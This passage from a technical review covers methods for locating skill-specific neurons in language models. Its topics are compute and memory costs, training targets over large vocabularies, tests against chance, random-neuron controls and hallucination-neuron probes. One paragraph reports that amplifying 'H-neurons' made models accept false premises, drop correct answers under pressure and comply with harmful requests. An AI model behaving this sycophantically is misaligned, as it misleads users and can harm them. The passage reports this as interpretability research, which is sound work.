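They had already scaled the experiment down to fit their compute budget by randomly sampling 51 of the 317 suitable facts about company headquarters and 25 of the 133 about musicians' instruments. Using every suitable fact would have required 2,868 masks for this one model.

By the same count, the three main models together have 2,430 masks for 437 facts. Elhelo and colleagues estimate that the total was about 2,200 hours on a graphics chip with 256 GB of memory, or about 54 minutes per mask. At the same number of operations per second, scoring the 500 examples would take about half a minute. Elhelo and colleagues also retrained the masks without the rule that kept them from sharing neurons. If they used the same facts, that check would have roughly doubled the computing time.

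Comparing skills in pairs takes even more compute, because the number of masks grows with the square of the number of skills. Elhelo and colleagues trained a separate mask for each ordered pair of formats, but only for one model and two sets of facts.

Scoring neurons first and then training a mask only on those with high scores can reduce the compute needed. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, did this for the connections in a circuit and report a 46 percent gain in speed with no loss of faithfulness. The gain may be smaller for neurons, since the whole model still has to run at every step of mask training. Scoring can also discard neurons that the mask would have kept, such as two neurons that back each other up and both have a gradient of zero.

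### Does a gradient score cost 144 forward passes?

In the table above, gradient scoring takes twice the compute of a forward pass. Wang, Liu and colleagues report a far higher figure in their paper on RACE. They used a profiler to count the operations in a run of Qwen3-4B with 64 input tokens and 16 generated ones. AttnLRP, the second gradient method in their comparison, is in the same family as RelP.

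| Measurement | Operations (trillions) | Relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reference | 0.130 | 1 |
| RACE, extra work | 0.082 | 0.63 |
| Activation × gradient, extra work | 18.77 | 144.3 |
| AttnLRP, extra work | 18.82 | 144.6 |

The reported reference of 0.130 trillion operations covers only the 16 generated tokens, not the prompt. With 4 billion parameters, a forward pass takes about 8 billion operations per token, which comes to 0.128 trillion for the 16 generated tokens and 0.64 trillion for all 80 tokens, including the prompt.

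The gradient figure appears to count the whole text many times. About 3.6 billion of the model's parameters lie outside the output layer, so one forward and one backward pass over 80 tokens take about 1.16 trillion operations. Sixteen such rounds take 18.6 trillion, very close to the reported number. The profiling protocol batches all the layers together, which rules out one round per layer. The most likely explanation is one round per generated token, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

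Most uses don't need 16 rounds, because a researcher can add up the log-probabilities of the 16 generated tokens and run a single backward pass from the sum, as in ordinary training. Dividing the reported figure by 16 gives about 1.17 trillion operations, which is 9 times the reference and twice the operations in a forward pass over all 80 tokens.

The fairest comparison counts every operation each method has to run. RACE needs about 0.67 trillion operations, which covers the forward pass over 80 tokens and its own extra work. The summed gradient needs 1.17 trillion if the text already exists and about 1.76 trillion if the model has to generate it first. That is two to three times as many operations as RACE, a much smaller difference than in the profiler table.

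The summed version does not give exactly the same score. Wang, Liu and colleagues set negative scores to zero for each token before averaging, so a neuron that helps with one token and hurts the next keeps its positive score for the first. In a summed pass, the two effects cancel. Scoring each token individually requires separate passes, but scoring the effect on the whole answer takes only one.

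RACE's reported figure of 0.63 seems correct for the generated tokens. RACE multiplies the layer's direction by the layer's output matrix to find how far each neuron's output vector points in that direction. The profiler count matches two multiplications of this size per token in every attention and feed-forward layer. One of them probably recomputes the layer's output, so reusing the output the model has already calculated might halve the overhead.

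### The training behind a simple score

Wang and colleagues' accuracy score requires little more than a threshold and a count, but the soft prompts it relies on have to be trained first. They trained five prompts per task with 8 examples per step, checked validation accuracy every 2,000 steps and stopped after six checks without improvement. Each prompt therefore took at least 12,000 steps, or 96,000 examples. The 127 prompt positions bring a short review sentence to about 150 tokens. On the 9-billion-parameter model, training five such prompts would take about nine times as much compute as training a remove-mask.

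RoBERTa-base, with 110 million parameters, is small enough to make this practical, but the experiments in the 2022 paper still took about 1,000 GPU hours in total. Using fewer training examples or a single prompt would reduce this time considerably, though a neuron's score would then depend more on chance.

### Storing activations, or not

Saving every activation quickly fills a disk. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so at two bytes each, one token takes about 0.9 MB and the 150,000 tokens of the scoring example take 138 GB. Skills that involve long answers take more space. Wang, Liu and colleagues scored Qwen3-4B on 705,426 generated tokens for MATH-500, about 1,400 per problem. Saving a two-byte number for every feed-forward neuron at every token would have taken nearly 500 GB.

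Running sums avoid this. RACE needs only the number of values so far, their mean and the sum SS of their squared distances from the mean. When the n-th value e arrives, the program updates

new mean = old mean + (e − old mean) / n

new SS = old SS + (e − old mean) × (e − new mean)

and discards e. For the values 2, 3, 2 and 1, the mean goes from 2 to 2.5, 2.33 and 2, while SS goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.67 and 2. The final values are the same as those from the full list. At four bytes per number, the two running values for all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B take less than 4 MB, however long the text is.

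Correlation can also be computed from running sums, and LAPE needs only a counter per neuron and language. Average precision ranks the examples, so it needs a value for each one. Saving one number per neuron and example is a good compromise. It takes about 0.6 GB for 500 examples on the 9-billion-parameter model, and researchers can later score the same examples against any new label.

### Settings and tests

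A researcher can get a set of any size from one ranking by cutting it at, say, 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, but a mask trained with one penalty gives only one set. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained the learned masks it used for comparison separately at different sparsity levels, with 5,000 steps per mask in one set of experiments. Gao and colleagues used 256 training runs per model and task, and this tuning multiplied the compute needed for a keep-mask far more than any choice of loss did. Based on the estimates in the table, 256 keep-masks on the 9-billion-parameter model would take as much compute as 32 remove-masks.

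Scoring methods have settings too, and most of the computation goes into evaluating them. Christ and colleagues tried eight cut-offs for MathNeuro and repeated each with five random samples of text, giving 40 altered versions of a model to test. They tried only a handful of factors for strengthening the weights because they judged that a full search for the best one would take too much computation. The scoring itself could have taken less, since two random samples of 100 or more examples already led to sets of weights that overlapped by roughly 95 percent or more.

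Every method then needs ablation runs to check its neurons, and these can take far more compute than finding them. Wang, Liu and colleagues scored code neurons on 378 problems. To test one set of neurons, they ran six benchmarks with 7,074 questions in total and averaged over three runs. That makes 21,222 answers, or about 56 for every problem used in scoring. Many of those answers are short, so the ratio in compute is probably lower. But each random set, alternative score or different number of neurons tested adds another 21,222 answers, however little compute the scoring takes.

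## Large vocabularies and free-form answers

Many of the tasks so far have answers from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative". But a language model can output any token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Gemma 2. A loss computed over all of them can need a lot of memory, and the researcher has to decide which tokens count as the right answer.

Having hundreds of classes or concepts is a separate problem from having a large vocabulary, because each class may need its own search. For example, judging sentiment with Gemma 2 involves a large vocabulary but only two classes, while finding neurons for a thousand word meanings involves many concepts and may not use the vocabulary at all.

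### Choosing a training target

At each position, the model ends with a vector r. Every token v has its own vector w_v in the output layer, and the token's logit is w_v · r. Its log-probability is

log p(v) = w_v · r − log Σ_k exp(w_k · r)

The first term involves only one token, but the second, the normaliser, involves the whole vocabulary. Some targets for a mask or a gradient score need more of this calculation than others.

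| Target | Logits needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two label words | 2, at one position | a shift to some third word |
| Logit difference | 2, at one position | the same |
| Probability of the answer's first token | all, at one position | everything after that token |
| Likelihood of the whole answer | all, at each answer token | other correct wordings |
| Full output distribution | all, at every position compared | which of the changes matter for the skill |

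The first two targets contain the same information, since the probability of one label word out of the two is the sigmoid of their logit difference. But the difference can keep growing after the probability levels off near 1, so training on the difference may keep rewarding changes that no longer affect the answer.

The logit difference between two labels and the probability computed over only those labels both ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose "Positive" has a logit of 5, "Negative" has 3 and "The" has 9. "Positive" has a probability of 88 percent over the two labels, but only 1.8 percent over all three tokens, because "The" is much more likely than either label. A researcher who uses a logit difference should therefore also check the two labels' combined probability over the whole vocabulary.

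The full distribution is a good target for preserving other abilities, because any change in the model's predictions increases the loss. Bayazit and colleagues used such a loss on WikiText-2. The full distribution is less suitable for defining the skill, because harmless changes in wording also increase the loss.

### The memory for the logits

Take a batch of 8 texts with 512 tokens each and a vocabulary of 256,000. At four bytes per number, the logits take

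8 × 512 × 256,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.2 GB

If only the last position of each text counts, they take

8 × 256,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 8 MB

A five-token answer needs five positions per text, or 41 MB, so saving memory doesn't justify training on the first token alone. The program has to select these positions before the output layer, because otherwise it builds the full table first.

Some losses do need every position, such as those that preserve a model's predictions on ordinary text. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) measured how much memory this takes for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on a batch of 8,192 tokens. One table of logits would take 8.4 GB at four bytes per number. The standard calculation needed about three times as much for the loss alone, probably because it keeps several tables of that size at once.

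| Method | Memory for the loss | Memory for loss and gradient | Time for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 24,000 MB | 28,000 MB | 208 ms |
| Automatically compiled PyTorch | 4,000 MB | 16,000 MB | 143 ms |
| Torch Tune, 8 chunks | 8,000 MB | 9,631 MB | 169 ms |
| Liger Kernels | calculated together | 1,474 MB | 304 ms |
| Cut Cross-Entropy | 1 MB | 1,164 MB | 145 ms |

Chunked methods, such as the ones in Torch Tune and Liger Kernels, split the calculation into chunks so that less of the table is in memory at a time. Smaller chunks save more memory but usually take longer. Wijmans and colleagues' Cut Cross-Entropy is a fused loss, which combines the output layer and the loss in one operation. It calculates small blocks of logits in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, adds them to a running total and discards them.

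Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with logits 2, 0, 1 and 3, and the program handles two at a time. The exponentials of the first two add up to 8.39, and those of the other two add up to 22.80. The total is 31.19, and its logarithm is 3.44. If the last token is the right one, its log-probability is 3 − 3.44 = −0.44, the same as the full table gives. In practice, the program also subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, because the exponentials of large logits would overflow.

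The backward pass recalculates each block of logits and uses the stored normaliser to turn them into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. Wijmans and colleagues found that fewer than 0.02 percent of these probabilities, or about 50 tokens out of 256,000, were large enough to matter at 16-bit precision. Their program skips blocks that contain none of these tokens. Without this shortcut, calculating the loss and gradient takes 357 milliseconds instead of 145. *Chronicals* (2026), a framework for fine-tuning language models, uses the same method.

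The memory saving should be even larger for neuron masks. Nearly all of the remaining 1,164 MB holds the gradient for the output layer's weights, which stay fixed during mask training. Training the mask requires only the gradient for the final vectors, which takes about 38 MB (2,304 two-byte numbers for each of the 8,192 tokens).

A ready-made fused loss may not fit the objective. Liger Kernels calculate the loss and its gradient in one step, so a researcher who wants a different loss, such as the squared distance from chance that Elhelo and colleagues used, has to change the low-level code. Cut Cross-Entropy keeps the two stages separate, so the researcher can change the loss between them. A KL divergence requires more work because it compares two full distributions. The program can also compute it in blocks, but it needs both models' logits for each block. Processing a few positions at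 a time is often the simplest solution.

### Scores that do not need the vocabulary

Accuracy, correlation, average precision and LAPE use only the neurons' activations, and RACE also uses the layer's output. None of these scores needs the model's logits, so a larger vocabulary doesn't make them harder to calculate. It can still affect the preparation, because training a soft prompt needs logits at the blank, and generating the answers that RACE scores needs logits for one new token at a time.

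Other methods score a neuron by how directly it promotes a particular token. For neuron j and token v, this direct effect on the logit is

h_j × (d_j · w_v)

if one ignores the final normalisation step. The product d_j · w_v depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for every neuron and token. For Gemma-2-9B, the table would have

602,112 × 256,000 ≈ 154 billion entries

and take 308 GB at two bytes each. The model's vectors have 3,584 entries, so filling the table takes about 1.1 × 10^15 operations, less than half of what it takes to run the model on the 500 examples in the earlier cost estimate. Storage is the main difficulty. If the researcher needs just one answer token, a single column of 1.2 MB is enough. Another option is to keep the ten highest tokens for each neuron and discard the rest as the calculation proceeds.

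A table of full effects, including those through later layers, would take far more computation because every prompt would need a separate backward pass for each of the 256,000 tokens.

Scoring the change in an answer's log-probability also takes longer than scoring its logit, because the normaliser depends on every token in the vocabulary. When Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga tested Llama2-7B, scoring by the increase in log-probability took 6.1 seconds on average, compared with 0.16 seconds for their gradient method. They left this score out of their tests on the 70-billion-parameter model because it needed too much memory.

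Wang, Liu and colleagues chose not to use token directions in RACE for a different reason. A middle-layer neuron may prepare information that later layers turn into an answer, so its output need not point towards the answer's token. A neuron can also point towards the right token without helping, if later layers erase what it adds. The researchers cite a small model in which later layers remove directions that earlier attention heads wrote, which makes the direct effect on the logits misleading. These are good reasons to be cautious about direct effects, especially in early layers.

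### One direction for a whole answer

A caption for a photograph has no single answer token. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, deal with this by combining the answer's tokens into one direction. They studied models that take both images and text, on four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading text in it, writing a caption and matching an image to a caption. The target direction is

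t = Σ α(v) w_v / ‖Σ α(v) w_v‖

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reference answer. For captions, the weight α(v) depends on how rare a token is:

α(v) = log[(N + 1) / (n_v + 1)] + 1

N is the number of examples, and n_v is the number whose reference captions contain the token. With 7,000 examples, a token that appears in all of them has a weight of 1. If "shoe" appears in 20 of them, its weight is log(7,001/21) + 1 ≈ 6.8. In the caption "A cat standing on top of a shoe", the direction therefore depends much more on "shoe" than on "a". For the other three tasks, which have a fixed set of possible answers, all tokens have equal weight.

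A neuron's contribution to the answer is then h_j × (d_j · t), a single number regardless of the answer's length. The final score also depends on attention. Wang, Hu and Jiang first identify the attention heads that matter most for the task. They replace each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measure how much every neuron's contribution falls. They then average these falls over heads and examples, and rank the neurons with the largest average falls highest.

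Masking the top 1 percent of neurons lowered the captioning score by 19.8 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 24.8 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while masking random neurons lowered it by 2.3 and 3.3 percent. Leaving out the attention heads reduced the drops to 6.2 and 10.5 percent. Choosing neurons by mean activation produced drops of 11.9 and 9.9 percent. The target direction makes it possible to score free-form answers, but most of the method's advantage seems to come from the attention heads.

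The direction also loses word order. "A cat on a shoe" and "a shoe on a cat" give the same t if they contain the same tokens. This may not matter much for captions, where much of the answer is naming the right objects, but it would be a serious fault for code or arithmetic, where reordering the symbols can change the result. For these skills, the likelihood of the whole answer is a better target because it scores each token in its context.

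### Shared first tokens and spelling variants

Elhelo and colleagues train their masks on the probability of the answer's first token. This works for "Paris" if the name is a single token, but it can fail for a company headquartered in New York. If switching off a set of neurons makes the model answer "New Delhi" instead, the probability of the first token, "New", can stay high even though the answer is now wrong.

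| | Probability of "New" | Probability of "York" after "New" | Probability of "New York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| With the neurons off | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The model has lost the fact, but the first-token loss changes by only 0.02. Training would therefore skip these neurons in favor of others that suppress "New", which might be neurons for any city whose name begins that way. Numbers have the same problem in models that split them into digits, since 512 and 587 both begin with 5.

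The likelihood of the whole answer avoids this problem, but long answers have lower likelihoods simply because they have more tokens. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens corrects for length but gives more weight to tokens that are easy to predict once the answer has begun, so researchers should compare answers of similar length where possible.

Spelling causes the opposite error. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a leading space. If ablation moves probability from one to the other, the loss changes as it would if the model had lost the fact. Capitalization can also matter. For one set of facts, Elhelo and colleagues wrote the names of musical instruments in lower case for OLMo-2-7B because the model did substantially better with "guitar" than with "Guitar".

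Their evaluation therefore ignores spacing and capitalization, lets the model generate three tokens, and accepts answers such as "Hmm, Paris". These checks keep a change of format from counting as lost knowledge, but they don't change the training target, so a mask may still select neurons that affect only the format. Summing the probabilities of all acceptable spellings during training would remove most of the incentive to select such neurons. The checks also don't distinguish between answers that share a first token, because the evaluation accepts any answer that begins with the correct token.

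A researcher can avoid both problems by making every answer a single token. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga did this with a multiple-choice format for all 22 of their tasks. However, neurons found this way may be specific to choosing among options, since Elhelo and colleagues found different neurons for the same fact in different formats.

### Scoring only the first generated token

RACE doesn't compare the model's answer with a correct one, but researchers must still choose which tokens to score. By default, RACE uses every token the model generates. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a version that uses only the first token of each answer. After the usual filtering against WikiText-2, they suppressed the top 1 percent of feed-forward neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B. The table shows percentage accuracy.

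| Benchmark | Unmodified | Neurons scored on all tokens | Neurons scored on first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 82.3 | 3.2 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 83.5 | 1.2 | 76.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 95.0 |
| AMC | 87.3 | 75.1 | 85.1 |

Neurons chosen from first tokens had far less effect on programming, possibly because the first token of an answer often belongs to an introduction or to the formatting around the code. The neurons active there may have little to do with writing a program.

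But the two versions also use very different amounts of data. The 378 problems provide 98,560 generated tokens but only 378 first tokens, about 260 times fewer. RACE's cautious bound also penalises small samples more heavily. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the number of observations, but the experiment can't separate the effect of sample size from that of token position. Scoring one randomly chosen token from each answer would separate the two, because it would keep the sample at 378 while including tokens from the code itself.

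Until someone runs that test, the safest choice is to score all the tokens that belong to the skill. In a coding answer, these are the tokens of the program, not of the introduction. In a mathematics answer, they include the reasoning as well as the final number, unless the researcher is interested only in how the model states its result.

### Tasks with many classes

Because Wang and colleagues' accuracy score separates only two groups at a time, they split three-label tasks such as MNLI into two-way decisions. All the splits use the soft prompts trained for the full task, so each extra split needs only another round of counting.

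They did not test the method on more than three classes. The news collection AG News has four topics and DBpedia has 14, but they kept only two from each, reasoning that recognising different topics requires essentially different skills. If so, combining the top neurons from many splits would list neurons for several skills rather than one.

The number of splits depends on how one makes them.

| Classes | Each class against the rest | Every pair of classes |
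|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 | 14 | 91 |
| 1,344 | 1,344 | 902,496 |

When there are many classes, the only practical choice is to compare each class with all the others. Each class is then rare in its own comparison, so average precision is a better score than accuracy. A fixed-size list of neurons also has less room for each class. With 14 topics, a list of 100 neurons has room for only about seven per topic.

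Suau and colleagues ranked every unit separately for each of 1,344 word senses, using average precision, rather than combining the classes. Each sense had between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contained a word with that meaning, and a similar range of sentences without the word. In RoBERTa-Large, they scored 221,184 units, including some in the attention layers. At four bytes each, the scores for every unit and sense would fit in 1.2 GB.

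For most senses, fewer than 50 units had an average precision of at least 0.95, and the median was seven. With at least 100 sentences of each kind, chance could hardly raise the best score from about 0.5 to 0.95, even in a search of so many units. But a unit with a high score may only be detecting a particular word, because the comparison sentences never contained that word.

A harder test supports this concern. For another 297 concepts, both groups of sentences contained the same word with different meanings, such as a written note and a musical note. Only 15 of these concepts (5 percent) had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.985. By comparison, 197 of the 1,344 senses (15 percent) had a unit that reached a stricter threshold of 0.997. A researcher who wants neurons for a meaning rather than a word should therefore include the same word with other meanings in the comparison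 set.

Some of the units do influence what a model writes. Suau and colleagues forced the top 50 units for "football" to be active in GPT-2 Large and prompted it with the opening of their own abstract. The model continued with sentences about coaches and shooting skills.

Training one mask per concept would be much slower. At the 54 minutes per mask estimated earlier, 1,344 masks would take about 50 days on one chip. Each mask would also have to spare 1,343 other concepts. The loss could include only a few of them at each step, so it would be easy to miss those closest to the target, such as "violin" for "viola". The rankings can help, because Suau and colleagues found that concepts with similar meanings share some of their top units. A researcher could first rank the units for every concept, then train masks for the few concepts that matter most, with each mask sparing the concepts whose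 top units overlap with its target's.

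## Checking neurons found by scoring

Some neurons will rank highest by chance even when no neuron in the model is involved in the skill. A high-scoring neuron may also respond to the skill without influencing it, or be one of many near-duplicates that happened to rank first. Chance is the easiest of these explanations to rule out, because checking for it requires little or no additional running of the model.

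### How well a useless neuron can score

Suppose that none of RoBERTa-base's 36,864 neurons carries any information about a two-valued label, so each one predicts it correctly half the time. On n examples, a neuron's accuracy then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Wang and colleagues' accuracy score also accepts reversed predictions, which gives every neuron two chances to look good, or 73,728 chances in all. A normally distributed quantity lands more than 4.2 standard deviations above its mean about once in 73,728 tries, so

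best accuracy by luck ≈ 0.5 + 4.2 × 0.5/√n

| Examples | Standard deviation | Best of 36,864 useless neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 80% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 65% |
| 872 | 0.017 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 53% |

A coin-flip calculation agrees with the first row. The probability of at least 40 heads in 50 flips is 0.0000119. Multiplying that by 73,728 neurons gives 0.88, so about one useless neuron should reach 80 percent on 50 examples.

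The usual validation set for SST-2 has 872 sentences. The best neuron scored 91.6 percent on it, far above the 57 percent limit on what luck could produce. Keeping the best of 127 prompt positions multiplies the number of chances by at most 127, which raises the limit only to 59 percent. The number of neurons matters much less than the number of examples. With the 602,112 neurons of Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, the limit on 872 examples is 58 percent.

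The formula assumes that the neurons are independent and the labels equally common. Shuffling the labels avoids both assumptions. The researcher assigns the labels to the examples at random, scores every neuron again, records the best score and repeats this many times. With saved activations, each repeat takes very little compute. The p-value is

p = (1 + shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one) / (1 + all shuffles)

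so 20 shuffles can never give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, used only 20 for each of their individual classifiers, because every shuffle meant training a classifier again, but 10,000 for their main comparison.

Testing the chosen neurons on new examples is another good check. A neuron that reached 80 percent by luck will fall back to about 50 percent. But a neuron that responds to something correlated with the label, such as the length of a review, will keep its score, so this check can't show what the neuron responds to.

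### Choosing the random neurons

Even when luck can't explain a neuron's score, the score shows only an association. The next check is to ablate the neurons found by scoring and compare the effect with that of ablating random neurons, much like Wang and colleagues' noise test. The random set should have as many neurons in each layer as the scored set, because some layers are more sensitive to ablation than others.

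Matching random control sets by layer may not be enough, because high-scoring neurons are often very active, and zeroing an active neuron changes the model more than zeroing a less active one, whatever the neuron does. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) addresses this in audio models that judge whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. It compares each set of neurons with 20 random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer. For the eight sets with the largest effects, it adds 20 more random sets that also match how often the neurons are on and their average gate value.

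The same paper notes that in tasks with two classes, any change that pushes the model towards one answer will look specific to the other class. If ablation makes a model call more reviews negative, accuracy falls on positive reviews and may rise on negative ones, so the ablated neurons look like "positive" neurons. Ablating random neurons could produce the same pattern.

One random set is too few for a reliable comparison. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that a few random sets happen to include neurons the model can't work without, so a handful of draws can misrepresent the typical damage. The spread in damage kept growing with more draws, which makes it a poor basis for comparison. It is safer to count how many random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set.

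In that paper, for 8 of 16 concepts, the neurons did more damage at the end of training than any of 320 random sets. These eight results remained significant after a Holm correction, which compensates for testing many concepts. With 16 concepts, the strongest result needs a p-value of 0.05/16 = 0.003125 or less, and the lowest that 320 random sets can give is 1/321 = 0.003115. With 20 random sets, no concept could have passed.

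### When ablation improves the skill

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons tied to six emotions and four rhetorical devices in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, April 2026). They measured how often each neuron was on for each label and kept the 1 percent with the lowest entropy, much as LAPE does for languages. They then disturbed these neurons in three ways, and the results should worry anyone who relies on scores alone. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

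| Label | Zeroing | Mean substitution | Tuned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.5 | +6.8 | −9.3 |
| Sadness | +4.3 | −1.1 | −8.6 |
| Anger | +7.9 | +5.8 | −10.1 |
| Fear | +1.2 | +5.4 | −7.9 |
| Surprise | −2.9 | −3.6 | −11.4 |
| Disgust | +3.5 | +5.6 | −14.3 |
| Metaphor | +3.4 | +5.6 | −7.3 |
| Hyperbole | +4.5 | +2.3 | −13.5 |
| Humour | +10.7 | +7.2 | −4.3 |
| Sarcasm | −4.2 | −5.8 | −10.6 |

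Zeroing the neurons improved accuracy for eight of the ten labels. Replacing each neuron's activation with the average activation of the unselected neurons in its layer improved accuracy for seven. Ordinary mean ablation would use the neuron's own average instead.

Only the tuned mask lowered accuracy for every label. It works in three steps.

1. Rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between sentences with and without the label, relative to their overall average, and take the top 10 percent.
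2. Reduce their activations without setting them all to zero. A coefficient α controls the strength.
3. Measure accuracy on development data, a set of examples kept for adjusting the method. If accuracy has not fallen, raise α and the selection threshold and try again.

Zheng and colleagues used the test data only once, after this tuning. They also tried the mask on other datasets. Accuracy there fell by an average of 9.3 points, compared with 9.7 on the original datasets, so the drop is not specific to the development sentences.

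But the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that these neurons matter for emotion or rhetoric, because the procedure continues until accuracy falls. Turning down enough neurons far enough would harm performance on almost any task. Accuracy also drops on held-out sentences, but the same would happen if the mask had damaged parts of the model that many tasks rely on.

A fair control would tune the same number of random neurons, with the same range of α and the same number of attempts. If the random neurons lowered accuracy by 3 points and the chosen ones by 10, the result would be convincing. Zheng and colleagues report no such control. The tuned mask also selects neurons by a new criterion, so its success cannot confirm that entropy chose the right neurons.

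They suggest that other neurons compensate when the chosen ones are set to zero, and that replacing activations with their mean preserves some useful information. Both are possible, but the entropy score may also have picked the wrong neurons. The published formula applies entropy to the raw probabilities, without first scaling them to add up to 1 as LAPE does, and treats lower scores as more selective. A neuron that is on for 0.1 percent of tokens under all six emotions scores 6 × 0.001 × 6.9 = 0.04. A neuron that is on for half the tokens in angry sentences and never otherwise scores 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35, so it ranks as less selective. A neuron that is on at every token scores 0, the best possible score. If the code followed the formula, the list could consist largely of neurons that are almost never on or almost always on.

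Zheng and colleagues also added the neurons' typical activations for a label while the model processed sentences without that label, and the model assigned the label more often. This shows that the neurons influence the answer. But their measure is the share of sentences that receive the label, so a model that answered "anger" to everything would get a perfect score for anger. It would help to know whether the model could still recognise the other emotions.

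### Passing the random test without being specific

Neurons can have a larger effect than random ones without being specific to a skill, as the unfiltered code neurons that Wang, Liu and colleagues found with RACE showed. Resampling the 12 neurons that Yavuz chose on capital-city questions had almost no effect, even though they had done well on several other checks. Zeroing them lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the same neuron was the strongest in all ten original questions, even after the two options were swapped.

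Yavuz's two-step questions, such as the one about *The Lion King*, gave a better result on the same kind of test. Patching the 12 neurons chosen for a question typically lowered that question's margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, enough to reverse the answer. Patching the same neurons on a different question lowered that question's margin by only 0.09 to 0.18 times its original size, so each group affected its own question much more than others.

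The neurons were less strongly tied to the particular intermediate answer. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85 to 92 percent of the margin. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the original answer and doesn't require the activations that go with "Simba". Comparing only with random neurons would not have revealed this.

### Finding hallucination neurons with a probe

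Ablation cannot show whether a second search would find the same neurons. Research on hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, shows how much this matters. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict hallucinations. Their team, which is not the OpenAI group that studied weight-sparse transformers, found the neurons in five steps.

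1. Ask the model each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly without admitting uncertainty.
2. Use GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as a name.
3. Measure every neuron's contribution at each token, and average it once over the answer tokens and once over the remaining tokens.
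4. Train a linear classifier to recognise the answer tokens of false responses. True answers and all the remaining tokens serve as counterexamples.
5. Keep the neurons to which the classifier gives a positive weight.

The contribution in step 3 is the length of what the neuron adds, divided by the length of the layer's total output:

contribution of neuron j = ‖h_j d_j‖ / ‖m‖

The two neurons from the RACE example are in a layer with output (3, 4). The first has activation 2 and output vector (1, 0.5), so its contribution is 2.24/5 = 0.45. The second has activation 4 and output vector (0.8, −0.6), so its contribution is 4/5 = 0.8. This measure ranks the second neuron first because it ignores direction, whereas RACE gives that neuron a score of 0.

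The classifier in step 4 is a sparse probe. It multiplies each neuron's contribution by a weight θ_j, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (|θ_1| + |θ_2| + … + |θ_D|)

where D is the number of neurons. The second term, called an L1 penalty, drives most weights to exactly 0. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the written description of the labels, because the published formula has true and false responses the wrong way round.

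On new TriviaQA answers, the H-neuron probes were right 70 to 84 percent of the time across six models, compared with 56 to 68 percent for probes on the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron probes also worked on biomedical questions. Results were less consistent on questions about invented things. In Mistral-7B, the H-neuron probe was right 91.1 percent of the time, but the random-neuron probe was also right 80.9 percent of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neuron probe was right 43.1 percent of the time, worse than guessing.

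Gao, Chen and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers under pressure and comply with harmful requests. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to go along with the user. They describe a random-neuron control for the probe but not for this experiment, so it's unclear how much of the change is specific to the H-neurons.

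They also chose λ partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the H-neurons suppressed. This is a sensible way to avoid general neurons, but good performance under suppression is then no longer independent evidence that the neurons are specific.

### The September 2026 audit

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in September 2026 in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They tested the models on TriviaQA, the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and NQ-Open, whose questions people had typed into a search engine. The probes again detected false answers, but their performance varied widely by dataset. For Gemma, the probability that a false answer scored higher than a true one was 0.97 on BioASQ, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on NQ-Open.

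They then ran three checks on the neurons selected in Gemma.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also selected with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

**Correlation.** Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. The probe could probably have used many of those neurons instead, so the H-neurons are not unique as predictors. But the result doesn't show that they are unusually redundant, because Cavus and colleagues don't report how often random neurons have such a close partner. With 348,160 neurons to search, it may be common. Two correlated neurons can also have different output vectors, so ablating one might have a different effect from ablating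 the other.

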